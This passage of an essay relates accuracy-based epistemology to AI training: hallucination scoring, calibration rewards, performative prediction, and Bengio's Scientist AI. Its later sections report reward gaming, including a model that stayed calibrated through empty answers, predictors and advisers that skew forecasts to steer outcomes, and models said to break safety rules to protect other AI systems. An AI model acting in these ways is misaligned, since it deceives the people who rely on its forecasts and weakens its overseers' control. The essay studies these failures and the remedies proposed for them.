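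Kiesewetter offers two alternatives, both of which put reasons before value. On one, responding well to reasons is a virtue, and a response that accords with a virtue is good to that extent. Suppose you rush to defend someone from an attacker, not realising that it is street theatre. Although you have protected nobody, you have acted courageously, which is good in itself. It doesn't follow that we should create dangers so that people can be brave. His explanation is that the act derives its value from the virtue, and that such derivative value never calls for promotion as such. Sylvan could perhaps borrow this explanation, since he thinks that a belief is good because it respects accuracy.

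On the other alternative, doing what one has reason to do is good simply because one has reason to do it, just as there is some good in keeping a trivial promise. This value can't be something to promote either, because if it gave us a further reason to act, we would be counting the first reason twice.

On both accounts the patient's belief about Stella Starlet is good, although the fact about her skin is worthless. The scientist's discoveries give her no epistemic reason to believe in God, because reasons for belief don't depend on what the belief would achieve. But both accounts presuppose that evidence gives us reasons, so a consequentialist who wants to know why it does will learn little from them.

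### The student with the paradox

All five philosophers can reject the scientist's bargain. They disagree more about Berker's student, who goes back to believing all three propositions even though she knows that one is false.

| Theory | The scientist's belief in God | The student's three beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Sylvan | Unjustified, because her evidence is against it | Unjustified, because she gives up instead of following the evidence |
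| Littlejohn | Not knowledge, even if God exists | Not knowledge, even where they are true |
| Andow | Wrong, because she deceives herself | Wrong, because she risks error to save effort |
| Gélineau | Unjustified, because a grant is no guide to the truth | Depends on how likely to be true a belief must be |
| Kiesewetter | She has no epistemic reason for it | Depends on how strong her reasons must be |

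Sylvan and Andow can condemn the student only because of why she returns to her beliefs. A more careful student might calmly decide that a probability of 2/3 is enough for belief and believe each proposition on that basis. She would be following her evidence, not deceiving herself. Sylvan could say that 2/3 is too low, but in a paradox with twenty propositions, each would have a probability of 0.95. If that is enough for belief, she may believe all twenty. Sylvan might do better to say only that she should have a credence of 0.95 in each.

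Littlejohn's theory doesn't need a threshold. The careful student has the same grounds for all her beliefs and knows that those grounds have led her to one falsehood, so she plausibly doesn't know any of the propositions. The author who admits that her book must contain mistakes is different, because she may have checked each claim separately and know most of them to be true. This is the most natural treatment of the case, and it doesn't depend on whether we promote knowledge or respect it.

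### What a consequentialist can ask in return

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that one strength of veritist consequentialism is that it can explain why we should respect our evidence. Sylvan's explanation is that respecting the truth consists in following the evidence. A consequentialist may suspect that he has simply defined "respect" to get this result, and may ask why Emily, with ten children waiting in the summerhouse, couldn't say that she respects the truth so much that she wants as much of it as possible.

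Sylvan acknowledges that he sharpens the ordinary notion of respect. He also relies on other theories of justification to show that justified beliefs are those that respond properly to evidence, so his own theory doesn't independently support that claim. His analogy with friendship helps only to a limited extent, because a friend you betray has a complaint against you, but as Piller says, we owe nothing to propositions. A better argument for Sylvan's view is that it can answer the swamping problem, since a belief that respects the truth can have a value of its own, as a kept promise can even when nobody benefits.

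The consequentialist can also ask how bad an error is. If the scientist's evidence supports a credence of 0.99 that there is no God, a drop to 0.9 is surely less serious than a drop to 0.01. Sylvan accepts that credences should minimise expected inaccuracy relative to the evidence, and is willing to measure inaccuracy with the Brier score. On that measure, the first drop adds 0.008 to her expected penalty and the second adds 0.96, nearly 120 times as much. He denies that this makes him a consequentialist, because he thinks respect for the truth explains why we should care about expected inaccuracy.

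But the score allows the trade-offs again unless he restricts how we use it. To condemn Emily's bribe, he needs Savage's formula, which leaves out how her credences would affect the children. Carr objected that a person who wants accurate beliefs has no obvious reason to care about that formula. Sylvan's theory could provide one, since a person who respects the truth is trying to fit her beliefs to the facts as her evidence presents them, rather than to produce facts that her beliefs will fit.

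Joyce's theorem remains true whichever theory of justification we accept, but it may no longer explain why credences should obey the laws of probability. If justified credences are those that match the probabilities the evidence supports, and those probabilities obey the laws, then justified credences will too, and the theorem isn't needed. But a theory of this kind assumes the laws instead of explaining them. Sylvan could use the theorem to explain them by arguing that holding dominated credences is disrespectful to the truth, since a person can work out that other credences are closer to it whatever the facts are. He would then have to let a gain on one proposition offset a loss on another, as Ankita does when she advises Bojan about the rain. He could still reject Emily's bribe, because Ankita's comparison holds the weather fixed, while the bribe increases accuracy only by changing what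 the children do. This limit on trade-offs would be principled, but weaker than Berker's complete ban.

Littlejohn is willing to do without the explanation. He argues that a credence that falls short of belief can't provide a fact to act on, so it lacks the value that makes beliefs good. He also asks why someone who cares about accuracy should have such credences. A person whose credence in rain is 0.7, in line with her evidence, has an expected Brier penalty of 0.21, while a person with no opinion has no penalty. The usual comparisons don't answer this, because they assume a fixed set of propositions about which everyone has some credence. But people often have to decide whether to take an umbrella before they know whether it will rain, and a standard that covers only outright belief doesn't settle how confident they should be.

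## Giving a machine an accuracy score as its training objective

Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use numerical scores to train and compare their models. They first train a model to predict the next word in a vast body of text. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which a rule scores the model's answers and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Whoever writes a scoring rule has to weigh truth against error, as James did, by deciding how much to reward a right answer and how much to penalize a wrong one. They also have to decide how to score "I don't know".

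### Grading rules for guessing and abstaining

The usual scoring rule gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this helps explain why models still "hallucinate", or state plausible falsehoods with confidence. They compare models to students who bluff in an exam that deducts nothing for mistakes. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

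They propose that a right answer should score 1, "I don't know" should score 0, and an error should lose t/(1 − t) points. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above t, by the formula in *Jamesian epistemology formalised* with R = 1 and W = t/(1 − t). If t = 0.75, an error loses 3 points, so an answer with a 0.6 chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and one with a 0.8 chance has 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2.

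Most tests don't work like this. Kalai and his co-authors examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave only partial credit.

They also explain why models produce falsehoods even before anyone grades their answers. The first stage of training uses the logarithmic score, which rewards a model for matching the probabilities of the text. If a birthday appears nowhere in the text, a well-calibrated model spreads its probability over many dates, so whichever date it produces will probably be wrong. In a simplified setting, they prove that the error rate on arbitrary facts like these should be at least roughly the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain, but grading by accuracy discourages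 this.

In a newer version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple remedy on four leading models of the time. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table gives the results per 100 questions, with the numbers of wrong answers calculated from the published scores.

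| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Right answers lost per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71, then 61 | 28, then 9 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 49, then 42 | 44, then 14 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 49, then 36 | 47, then 15 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37, then 34 | 30, then 20 | 0.3 |

The remedy lowers every model's plain accuracy score, but it would raise all four scores with a deduction of just 0.6 points per error. A developer who cares about the accuracy ranking therefore has a reason to reject the remedy, even though it removes between a third and two thirds of a model's errors.

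Kalai and his co-authors recommend stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. No single penalty suits every use, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. When they stated the scoring, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better answering "I don't know" to everything.

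This experiment shows that a different score would favour a more cautious technique, but it does not show that adopting the score would give developers more reliable models. Kalai and colleagues also concede that people rarely state a penalty when they ask a question, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes another source of overconfidence, which new exam rules would not remove. Many developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and the raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

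Models also differ far more than one would expect if grading were the main cause of made-up answers. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test in which 57 models classified invented species of microbe and could answer "NA" for unknown ones. The share of made-up answers ranged from 0.5% to 92%, although popular benchmarks reward every model for guessing. GPT-5-nano, a small version of GPT-5, did best, slightly better than GPT-5. But because none of the species exist, a model that always answered "NA" would have had a perfect score, so the test can't distinguish good judgement from excessive caution.

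### Training with proper scoring rules

A penalty for errors can teach a model whether its chance of being right is above some threshold, but not what that chance is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead have the model state a confidence q with each answer. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

The second term is the Brier penalty. If an answer has probability p of being right, stating a confidence of p maximizes the expected reward, which is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the expected reward is highest when the machine gives the most likely answer and states its true probability.

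The training objective must also reward being right, because with the Brier penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Damani and his co-authors tried using only the penalty on a model they had already trained for accuracy. It soon produced only empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so it was perfectly calibrated and never right. Strict propriety doesn't prevent this, because it concerns the best credence in a given proposition, and here the model's own answer determines which proposition the rule scores. The model can therefore cherry-pick propositions, which is what Joyce and Weatherson complained had been done in the Imps case.

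The logarithmic score has a similar problem even when a right answer earns a point. The expected reward for an honest answer is then p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is between 0 and about 0.65. In that range, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence does better, because it scores 0. In a toy task of predicting the next draw from five options, a model trained with this reward gave an invalid answer nearly every time, and its accuracy was 0%, compared with 34.4% for the Brier version.

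For their main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, after grouping answers by confidence.

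| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

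The combined reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and greatly improved calibration. Most of the improvement came from the reward itself, since prompting the accuracy-trained model to reflect on its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The result held for two other models, but for the newer one, Qwen3-8B, the error fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

Good calibration in this sense doesn't make a model's credences coherent. The reward scores each answer separately, and on unfamiliar subjects the trained model's confidence in incompatible answers to the same question often added up to more than 1. By Joyce's theorem, some other set of credences in those answers would be more accurate whichever answer was right.

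Several papers develop the method. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning, before it reaches an answer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) warns that some recent rewards are not proper, so they don't necessarily encourage calibration. It gives the example of a reward based on the absolute difference between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy.

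*SanSi* (2026) describes a model that gives a probability to each of several options and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The reward is 1 minus the chosen option's probability if the choice is right, and the negative of that probability if it is wrong. In all three pairs of training runs, this method had a lower calibration error than ordinary training on the correct answers (0.064 to 0.093, compared with 0.079 to 0.100), but its accuracy was slightly lower in two. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning is unnecessary when the correct answers are known, because training directly on a proper score reaches the same optimum with less noise.

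### What an average over questions permits

A model's average accuracy can improve while it gets worse on some questions, and the average doesn't measure how often this happens. When accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, for example, the model may have kept every right answer it had before. The figures would be the same if it had lost 37 right answers per 100 questions and gained about 60 others.

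Damani and colleagues trained one model first on 500 examples of careful reasoning about uncertainty, then on mathematics problems with the combined reward. Its accuracy rose from 56.1% to 72.2% on mathematics but fell from 47.8% to 43.8% on five other datasets. Its calibration error on those five datasets also fell, from 0.45 to 0.18. A developer who looked only at calibration would conclude that the model had improved on every subject.

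They looked through the model's answers and found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning, then wrote an apparently random number in the space for the final answer. Telling it to put numbers there only for mathematics questions raised its accuracy to 49.8%. Most of the loss therefore came from a habit learned in the mathematics training, not from lost knowledge.

This differs from the grant-seeking scientist's exchange, because her false belief enables her discoveries. The random numbers were a side effect of adjusting one system that handles every subject, and they didn't help the model with mathematics. But an average is calculated the same way in both cases, regardless of how a loss is connected with a gain.

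A model could earn a good average score by answering like Berker's man who thinks no number is prime. Suppose it says "not prime" about every number up to a million, always with a confidence of 0.92. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its average reward under the combined rule is about 0.85 out of 1, but it is wrong about every prime. A model that could test for primes would score higher, so training might eventually produce one, but the score doesn't show that all the errors are about primes.

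Something similar happened by accident in the experiment. The model trained only to give right answers stated 85% to 100% confidence on nearly everything, so it looked well calibrated on a set of common-sense questions that it answered correctly about 90% of the time. Reporting results separately for each subject would expose some of these problems, but each subject's score would still be an average over questions.

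### A score used in training and a goal of the system

An epistemic consequentialist describes what a believer should do if accuracy is the aim. Training a model with an accuracy score doesn't show that the model has that aim. The training procedure uses the score to calculate adjustments to the model, and the finished model may contain nothing that represents the score.

The reward in *SanSi* makes the difference exact. Suppose there are two options, and the first has an 80% chance of being right. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, its average reward is 0. With 0.65 and 0.35, it would be

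0.65 × (0.8 − 0.65) + 0.35 × (0.2 − 0.35) = 0.045

This is the highest average available, so an agent maximising its reward would state 0.65. The training procedure leads to 0.8 instead, because it calculates each adjustment as if the reward were a fixed number, even though changing the probabilities also changes the reward. The system therefore becomes well calibrated without maximising its reward.

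The other experiments also fit the view that training instils habits. Answering history or science questions with random numbers scores nothing under any of the rewards, so a system pursuing those rewards would have little reason to do it. When Damani and colleagues used the logarithmic reward on HotpotQA, deliberately wrong answers would have scored better on any question where the best answer had less than a 65% chance of being right. The model didn't learn to give them, and its accuracy was 59.5%. In the toy task, the model did learn to give wrong answers, but that isn't evidence of a goal either, because training can find such a loophole by trying answers at random and reinforcing the ones that score well, even if the system has no plan to exploit it.

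In the open rubric experiment, the models came closer to pursuing a score, because each question included the scoring rule and the models changed how often they abstained. But following a rule for one question is different from having accuracy as a lasting aim, and the models followed the rule badly when penalties were high.

A believer can accept Emily's epistemic bribe for the sake of accuracy only if they see that a false belief will lead to true ones. A training procedure can make a model lose right answers on some questions and gain more on others without the model foreseeing anything, so the model need not have accepted a trade-off.

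## Whether a system that maximises accuracy starts to steer the world

A system whose forecasts affect events can become more accurate by changing the events as well as by learning about them. For example, customers who believe a forecast that their bank will fail may withdraw their money and make the forecast true. A language model's answer about someone's birthday, by contrast, doesn't change the date.

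*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a news service that scores its software on how well it predicts which articles people will click. The software can raise its score by learning more about its readers, but also by changing their interests or driving away the readers who are hardest to predict. *Performative Prediction* (2023) adds that a firm with a lot of influence over people may gain by steering them, while a firm with little influence can only get better at predicting them. A system that pursued accuracy might also try to know more by acquiring data, computing power or control over whatever it has to predict.

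### A forecast that changes what it predicts

The idea that a published forecast can make itself true or false is old. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) credits Grunberg and Modigliani with proving in 1954 that a forecast can influence events and still be calibrated. The term "performative prediction" comes from a 2020 paper by Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, who studied models that developers retrain on data the models have influenced.

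Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p for some event, and the announcement gives the event a chance of

q = 0.2 + 0.5p

A forecast is self-consistent if it equals the chance it produces. Here p = 0.2 + 0.5p, so the only self-consistent forecast is 0.4. The expected Brier penalty is again the uncertainty plus the error, q(1 − q) + (p − q)², but this forecaster can change the uncertainty too. Substituting q = 0.2 + 0.5p gives a total of 0.2 + 0.1p, which is lowest at p = 0.

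| Forecast | Chance it produces | Uncertainty | Error | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

A forecaster who announces 0 tells people that the event won't happen when it has a one in five chance. Compared with the honest forecast, this adds 0.04 to the penalty for error but removes 0.08 of uncertainty, so the false forecast scores better. It also halves the chance of the event. The logarithmic score has the same fault, but less severely. The forecast that scores best under it is about 0.18, which produces a chance of 0.29 and an expected penalty of 0.64, compared with 0.67 for the honest forecast.

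Leap has the same structure, with the jumper's chance of success equal to his credence that he will succeed. But the jumper's chance depends on what he believes, whereas a forecaster can announce 0 while privately knowing that the chance is 0.2, and so can say something false without believing it.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that the example is typical. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where only one forecast is self-consistent but another scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how events respond to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

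On the Brier score, for a yes-or-no event, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the chance it produces is at most the forecast's distance from ½ multiplied by its influence. Influence is the most that the chance can move for each unit of change in the forecast. In the example, the limit is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the actual gap is 0.2. In 948 random simulations with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probabilities was 0.10.

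For yes-or-no events, a specially designed scoring rule can make this gap as small as one likes, but the rule is impractical. To keep forecasts within 0.01 of the truth when the influence is 0.5, this rule must penalise a small misreport about 360 times as heavily when the chance is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small.

Honesty doesn't always settle what to announce, either. In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank, and three forecasts are self-consistent: 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected Brier penalty, 0.09, although publishing 0.9 probably ruins the bank. The best-scoring forecast is 1, which by their formula produces a 95% chance of a run and so has an expected penalty of only 0.05.

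### Accuracy as a measure, a training signal and a goal

A scoring rule that favours a false forecast doesn't by itself make any system produce one, because that depends on how people use the score. In the simplest case, they use it to measure the accuracy of forecasts already made. If one forecaster always announces 0.4 and another, in a similar town, always announces 0, a newspaper comparing their records will rank the second one higher. The comparison is misleading, but it affects events only if someone uses it to choose forecasters. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) links some performative cases to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target, but denies that the two are the same subject. The newspaper's comparison supports this, because it is misleading even if neither forecaster is trying to score well.

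Accuracy can also be a training signal, and the same score can then train an honest forecaster or a dishonest one, depending on whether the model gets credit for changing events. Suppose developers begin by announcing 0 and retrain their model each month on what happened. The event occurs 20% of the time, so the model learns to announce 0.2. That announcement raises the chance to 0.3, and the next forecasts are 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375, approaching the honest forecast of 0.4. This happens because the procedure fits the forecast to each month's events, taking them as given. If it also gave the model credit for changing the events, it would minimise the total penalty of 0.2 + 0.1p, which leads to a forecast of 0.

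Perdomo and his co-authors proved that retraining converges on a "performatively stable" model, one that fits the data it produces, if the loss is well behaved and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. In the example, the influence has to be below 1. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) recounts this result and extends the theory to online algorithms with low regret, meaning that no fixed forecast would have done much better in hindsight. These algorithms reach a randomised kind of stability, but *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that they may have to release a great many models first, and looks for ways to reduce that number.

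Stability of this kind is a weak guarantee. Suppose an event happens if and only if the forecast is below ½. A forecaster who alternates between 0.49 and 0.51 will see the event half the time and score almost as well as someone who had announced ½ throughout. Yet the event always happens when the forecast is 0.49 and never when it is 0.51. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* similarly shows that perfectly calibrated forecasts can explain none of the variation in outcomes.

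Retraining can also do harm without any pressure to steer. In the bank example, developers who start with a forecast of 0.55 will end up near 0.1, while those who start with 0.65 will end up near 0.9. The starting forecast therefore determines whether a run becomes likely, although nothing in the procedure favours one.

Krueger and colleagues tested when training rewards a model for steering. In one test, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers, and its best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts slightly more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. That prediction adds 0.25 to its expected squared error on the first number and removes all of its error on the second. This is an epistemic bribe like Emily's, except that the reward arrives a round later.

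Ordinary training, which adjusts the model to reduce its error in the current round, almost never led models to take the bribe. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many models side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the models often took the bribe. The measure of accuracy was the same, but the replacement step selected models that had made their own future easier to predict.

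Leaving out the outer loop isn't always enough. In a second test, an agent could give up half a point now to gain a full point in the next round, and the training was supposed to count only the current round. Q-learning, a standard method, still trained the agent to make the sacrifice 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it tended to make sacrifices in rounds where it was also collecting the reward for an earlier sacrifice. The method counted this correlation as a benefit of sacrificing. An evidential decision theorist would reason in a similar way.

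The researchers also simulated a news service whose readers grew more interested in whatever they saw and left if they disliked it. Population-based training made the recommendations more accurate, but it also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. Above 60% accuracy, models trained this way caused more change than equally accurate models trained in the ordinary way. Moving models between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own influence, largely solved the problem in the two simple tests but not in this one. The simulation assumed the readers' reactions, so it shows how selection can exploit them but not how strong they are in real life.

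A system pursues accuracy through action when it chooses what to do by working out what would make it more accurate. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) lists several ways a predictor might come to influence events to improve its score. It might learn to search possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score. Selection outside the main training procedure, through population-based training or commercial competition, might favour predictors that influence events. Or a model trained only on past events might keep seeking accuracy once people start using it and it knows it can affect the outcome.

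A system with this goal would announce 0 in the worked case. It would also value information, such as the result of the doctor's test, and anything that helped it get more. Greaves considers only the adoption of credences, which would exclude such reasons for acting, but a machine that acts has no such restriction unless its developers build one in. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites arguments that nearly any goal gives a capable system reasons to preserve itself and acquire power, and acknowledges the worry that this includes the goal of accuracy.

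A system that has accuracy as its goal is subject to all the usual problems of optimisation. If accuracy is only a training signal, these problems arise only to the extent that the training procedure rewards effects on the world or produces a system that has accuracy as its goal. If accuracy is only a measure, it may be misleading, but it has no effect until someone acts on it.

Developers are already training language models to forecast real events. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.190 for a group of models trained on 100,000 historical questions, 90,000 of them synthetic. Because the questions were historical, no forecast could affect the answers during training. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that generates about 2,000 new questions a day, waits for the outcomes and trains models on them, so its forecasts come before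 the events. An experimental model presumably has too few readers to influence those events much, but a widely used one trained this way might. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a model learns to look for its own information. Training reduced its searches from 3.8 to 2.25 per attempt, while its accuracy rose and its calibration error fell by 31%.

### Removing the reward for influence

One remedy is to score only forecasts that nobody sees. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) applies this to an "oracle", a powerful AI system that only answers questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that a separate mechanism occasionally hides the oracle's answer from its users, and the oracle receives a score only then. The oracle therefore scores best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

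Suppose the event in the worked case has a chance of 0.3 when there is no forecast. The oracle should answer 0.3, and gains nothing by answering 0. But if people read the answer, the chance becomes 0.35, so the forecast is wrong in the case where people can use it. This is acceptable for warnings, which people want to prove wrong, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what will happen after the forecast appears. The oracle must also maximise only its score on the present question. Otherwise it could use an answer that people read today to make tomorrow's hidden question easier. The 2017 paper therefore requires that tasks stay separate, and that users take precautions when they have several oracles.

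Forecasters can also make conditional predictions. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) imagine officials who impose social distancing if and only if a forecast gives many Covid-19 cases a probability above ½. If distancing always prevents the cases and nothing else does, every forecast is wrong. But a forecaster can correctly say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it. This works if the forecast affects cases only through the officials' decision. If a frightening forecast also makes people stay at home, the problem returns.

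Conditional predictions can give an adviser a new incentive to lie, which Hudson illustrates with an example from Othman and Sandholm. A manager will choose whichever of two plans is more likely to succeed. The first has a 50% chance and the second 25%. If the adviser is honest, the manager picks the first plan, and the adviser's expected penalty on the logarithmic score is 0.69. If the adviser says the first plan has only a 20% chance, the manager picks the second, and the expected penalty falls to 0.56 because that plan's result is easier to predict. The lie halves the manager's chance of success, and nobody discovers it because nobody tries the first plan.

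Hudson proposes using at least two advisers and scoring each by how much better it does than the others. A more predictable outcome then helps them all equally, so it gives none an advantage. Suppose the manager goes by the most optimistic forecast for each plan. If one adviser understates the first plan, a rival can give an honest forecast, the manager will choose that plan, and the expected penalty will be 0.92 for the adviser that understated it and 0.69 for the rival. Hudson proves that, among scoring rules that don't favour particular outcomes, only zero-sum rules of this kind can reliably lead the manager to the best plan. Developers are therefore unlikely to create the right incentives by accident.

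The main proofs assume that every adviser knows the true probabilities, and the experiments use a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. When training gave a single predictor credit for influencing a simulated decision-maker, the predictor became more accurate about the actions chosen but less accurate about the others, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Competitive training prevented this and also reduced manipulation in a predictor that had already learned it. When the two competing forecasts differed, it reduced manipulation faster than removing the credit for influence did.

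Boeken and colleagues suggest scoring a forecast only on its distance from the chance it produces. In the worked case the score is then (p − q)², which is 0 for a forecast of 0.4 and 0.04 for a forecast of 0. Nobody observes q, but there are ways to estimate (p − q)². If the same forecast applies to two independent events, for instance, the product of its two errors equals (p − q)² on average. A forecaster scored this way gains nothing from making events more predictable, and would be indifferent between the three honest forecasts about the bank. But the estimate needs more than one outcome, and many important events happen only once.

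### The Scientist AI proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a more general solution, a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing any goal in it. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, who made the proposal, think the main danger in current AI development is the effort to build agents that plan and act on their own. A Scientist AI could help researchers and serve as a guardrail by estimating the risk of what an agent is about to do. The proposal relies on the claim that a system can predict what agents will do, and what their actions will lead to, without being an agent itself.

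The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues develops this into a formal argument. The system's Predictor estimates the probability of statements in ordinary language. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating initial probabilities on all the data. Two features of the training are supposed to keep it from acquiring goals.

First, the data separate facts from what people say. If someone writes in an article that a drug works, the system records only that they wrote it, and treats the drug's effectiveness as a separate hypothesis that might explain why they wrote it. A model that learns to continue human text may pick up human drives as well as facts. *AI Safety* (2026), which places the Scientist AI within a wider system of independent checks, suggests that such imitation could explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems.

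The second is "consequence-invariant" training, which depends only on a fixed set of data and the initial probabilities. Developers may not reward the Predictor for what happens after people use its forecasts, or choose between saved versions by how accurate each proved in use. This excludes the credit for influence that leads to a forecast of 0 in the worked case and the outer loop in Krueger's experiments. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own forecasts, because those effects are facts about the world.

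Bengio and colleagues then argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by chance. They prove, under stated conditions, that the probability is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones that do equally well on the training objective, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, such as repeatedly underestimating the risk of related actions, and C to be modest because training never rewards such errors.

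The theorem is only as reassuring as these two numbers, and both are supported by argument rather than measurement. A critic could say that a Predictor good enough to model scheming people must contain something that works out schemes, and that this may make dangerous errors more common than they would be among random errors. Bengio and colleagues answer that a hidden planner would have to show up in the system's explanations or else produce a consistent pattern of errors, which the training penalises. They concede that they haven't fully solved the problem of getting a model to report its internal beliefs, since some may not be expressible in words.

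They also say that their argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, interactions between several Predictors, or the safety of agents that people build around a Predictor. The posterior may miss a hazard if the data contain too little about it. There is a list of requirements for separating facts from claims, but no working algorithm yet.

Another difficulty is that selection can happen between training runs. The design allows developers to record the effects of earlier forecasts and include them in a later model's training data. This resembles the monthly retraining in the worked case, which leads to 0.4, not 0. But if a company keeps the versions that customers find most accurate and drops the others, it selects in the way the design forbids. Competition between companies could have the same effect without anyone deciding on it. Consequence-invariance therefore restricts how companies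 choose their products as well as how they train them.

The design also has to specify which forecast to publish when several would be true. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to a separate program, the scaffold, which people can inspect. The Predictor estimates what would follow from each possible announcement, and the scaffold chooses among the self-consistent ones by explicit rules. This division resembles Konek and Levinstein's distinction between fitting the world and changing it. In the bank example, the scaffold could publish 0.1 instead of 0.9 because a run would hurt people. Both forecasts would be equally accurate, so whoever writes the rules has to decide on other grounds which outcome is better.
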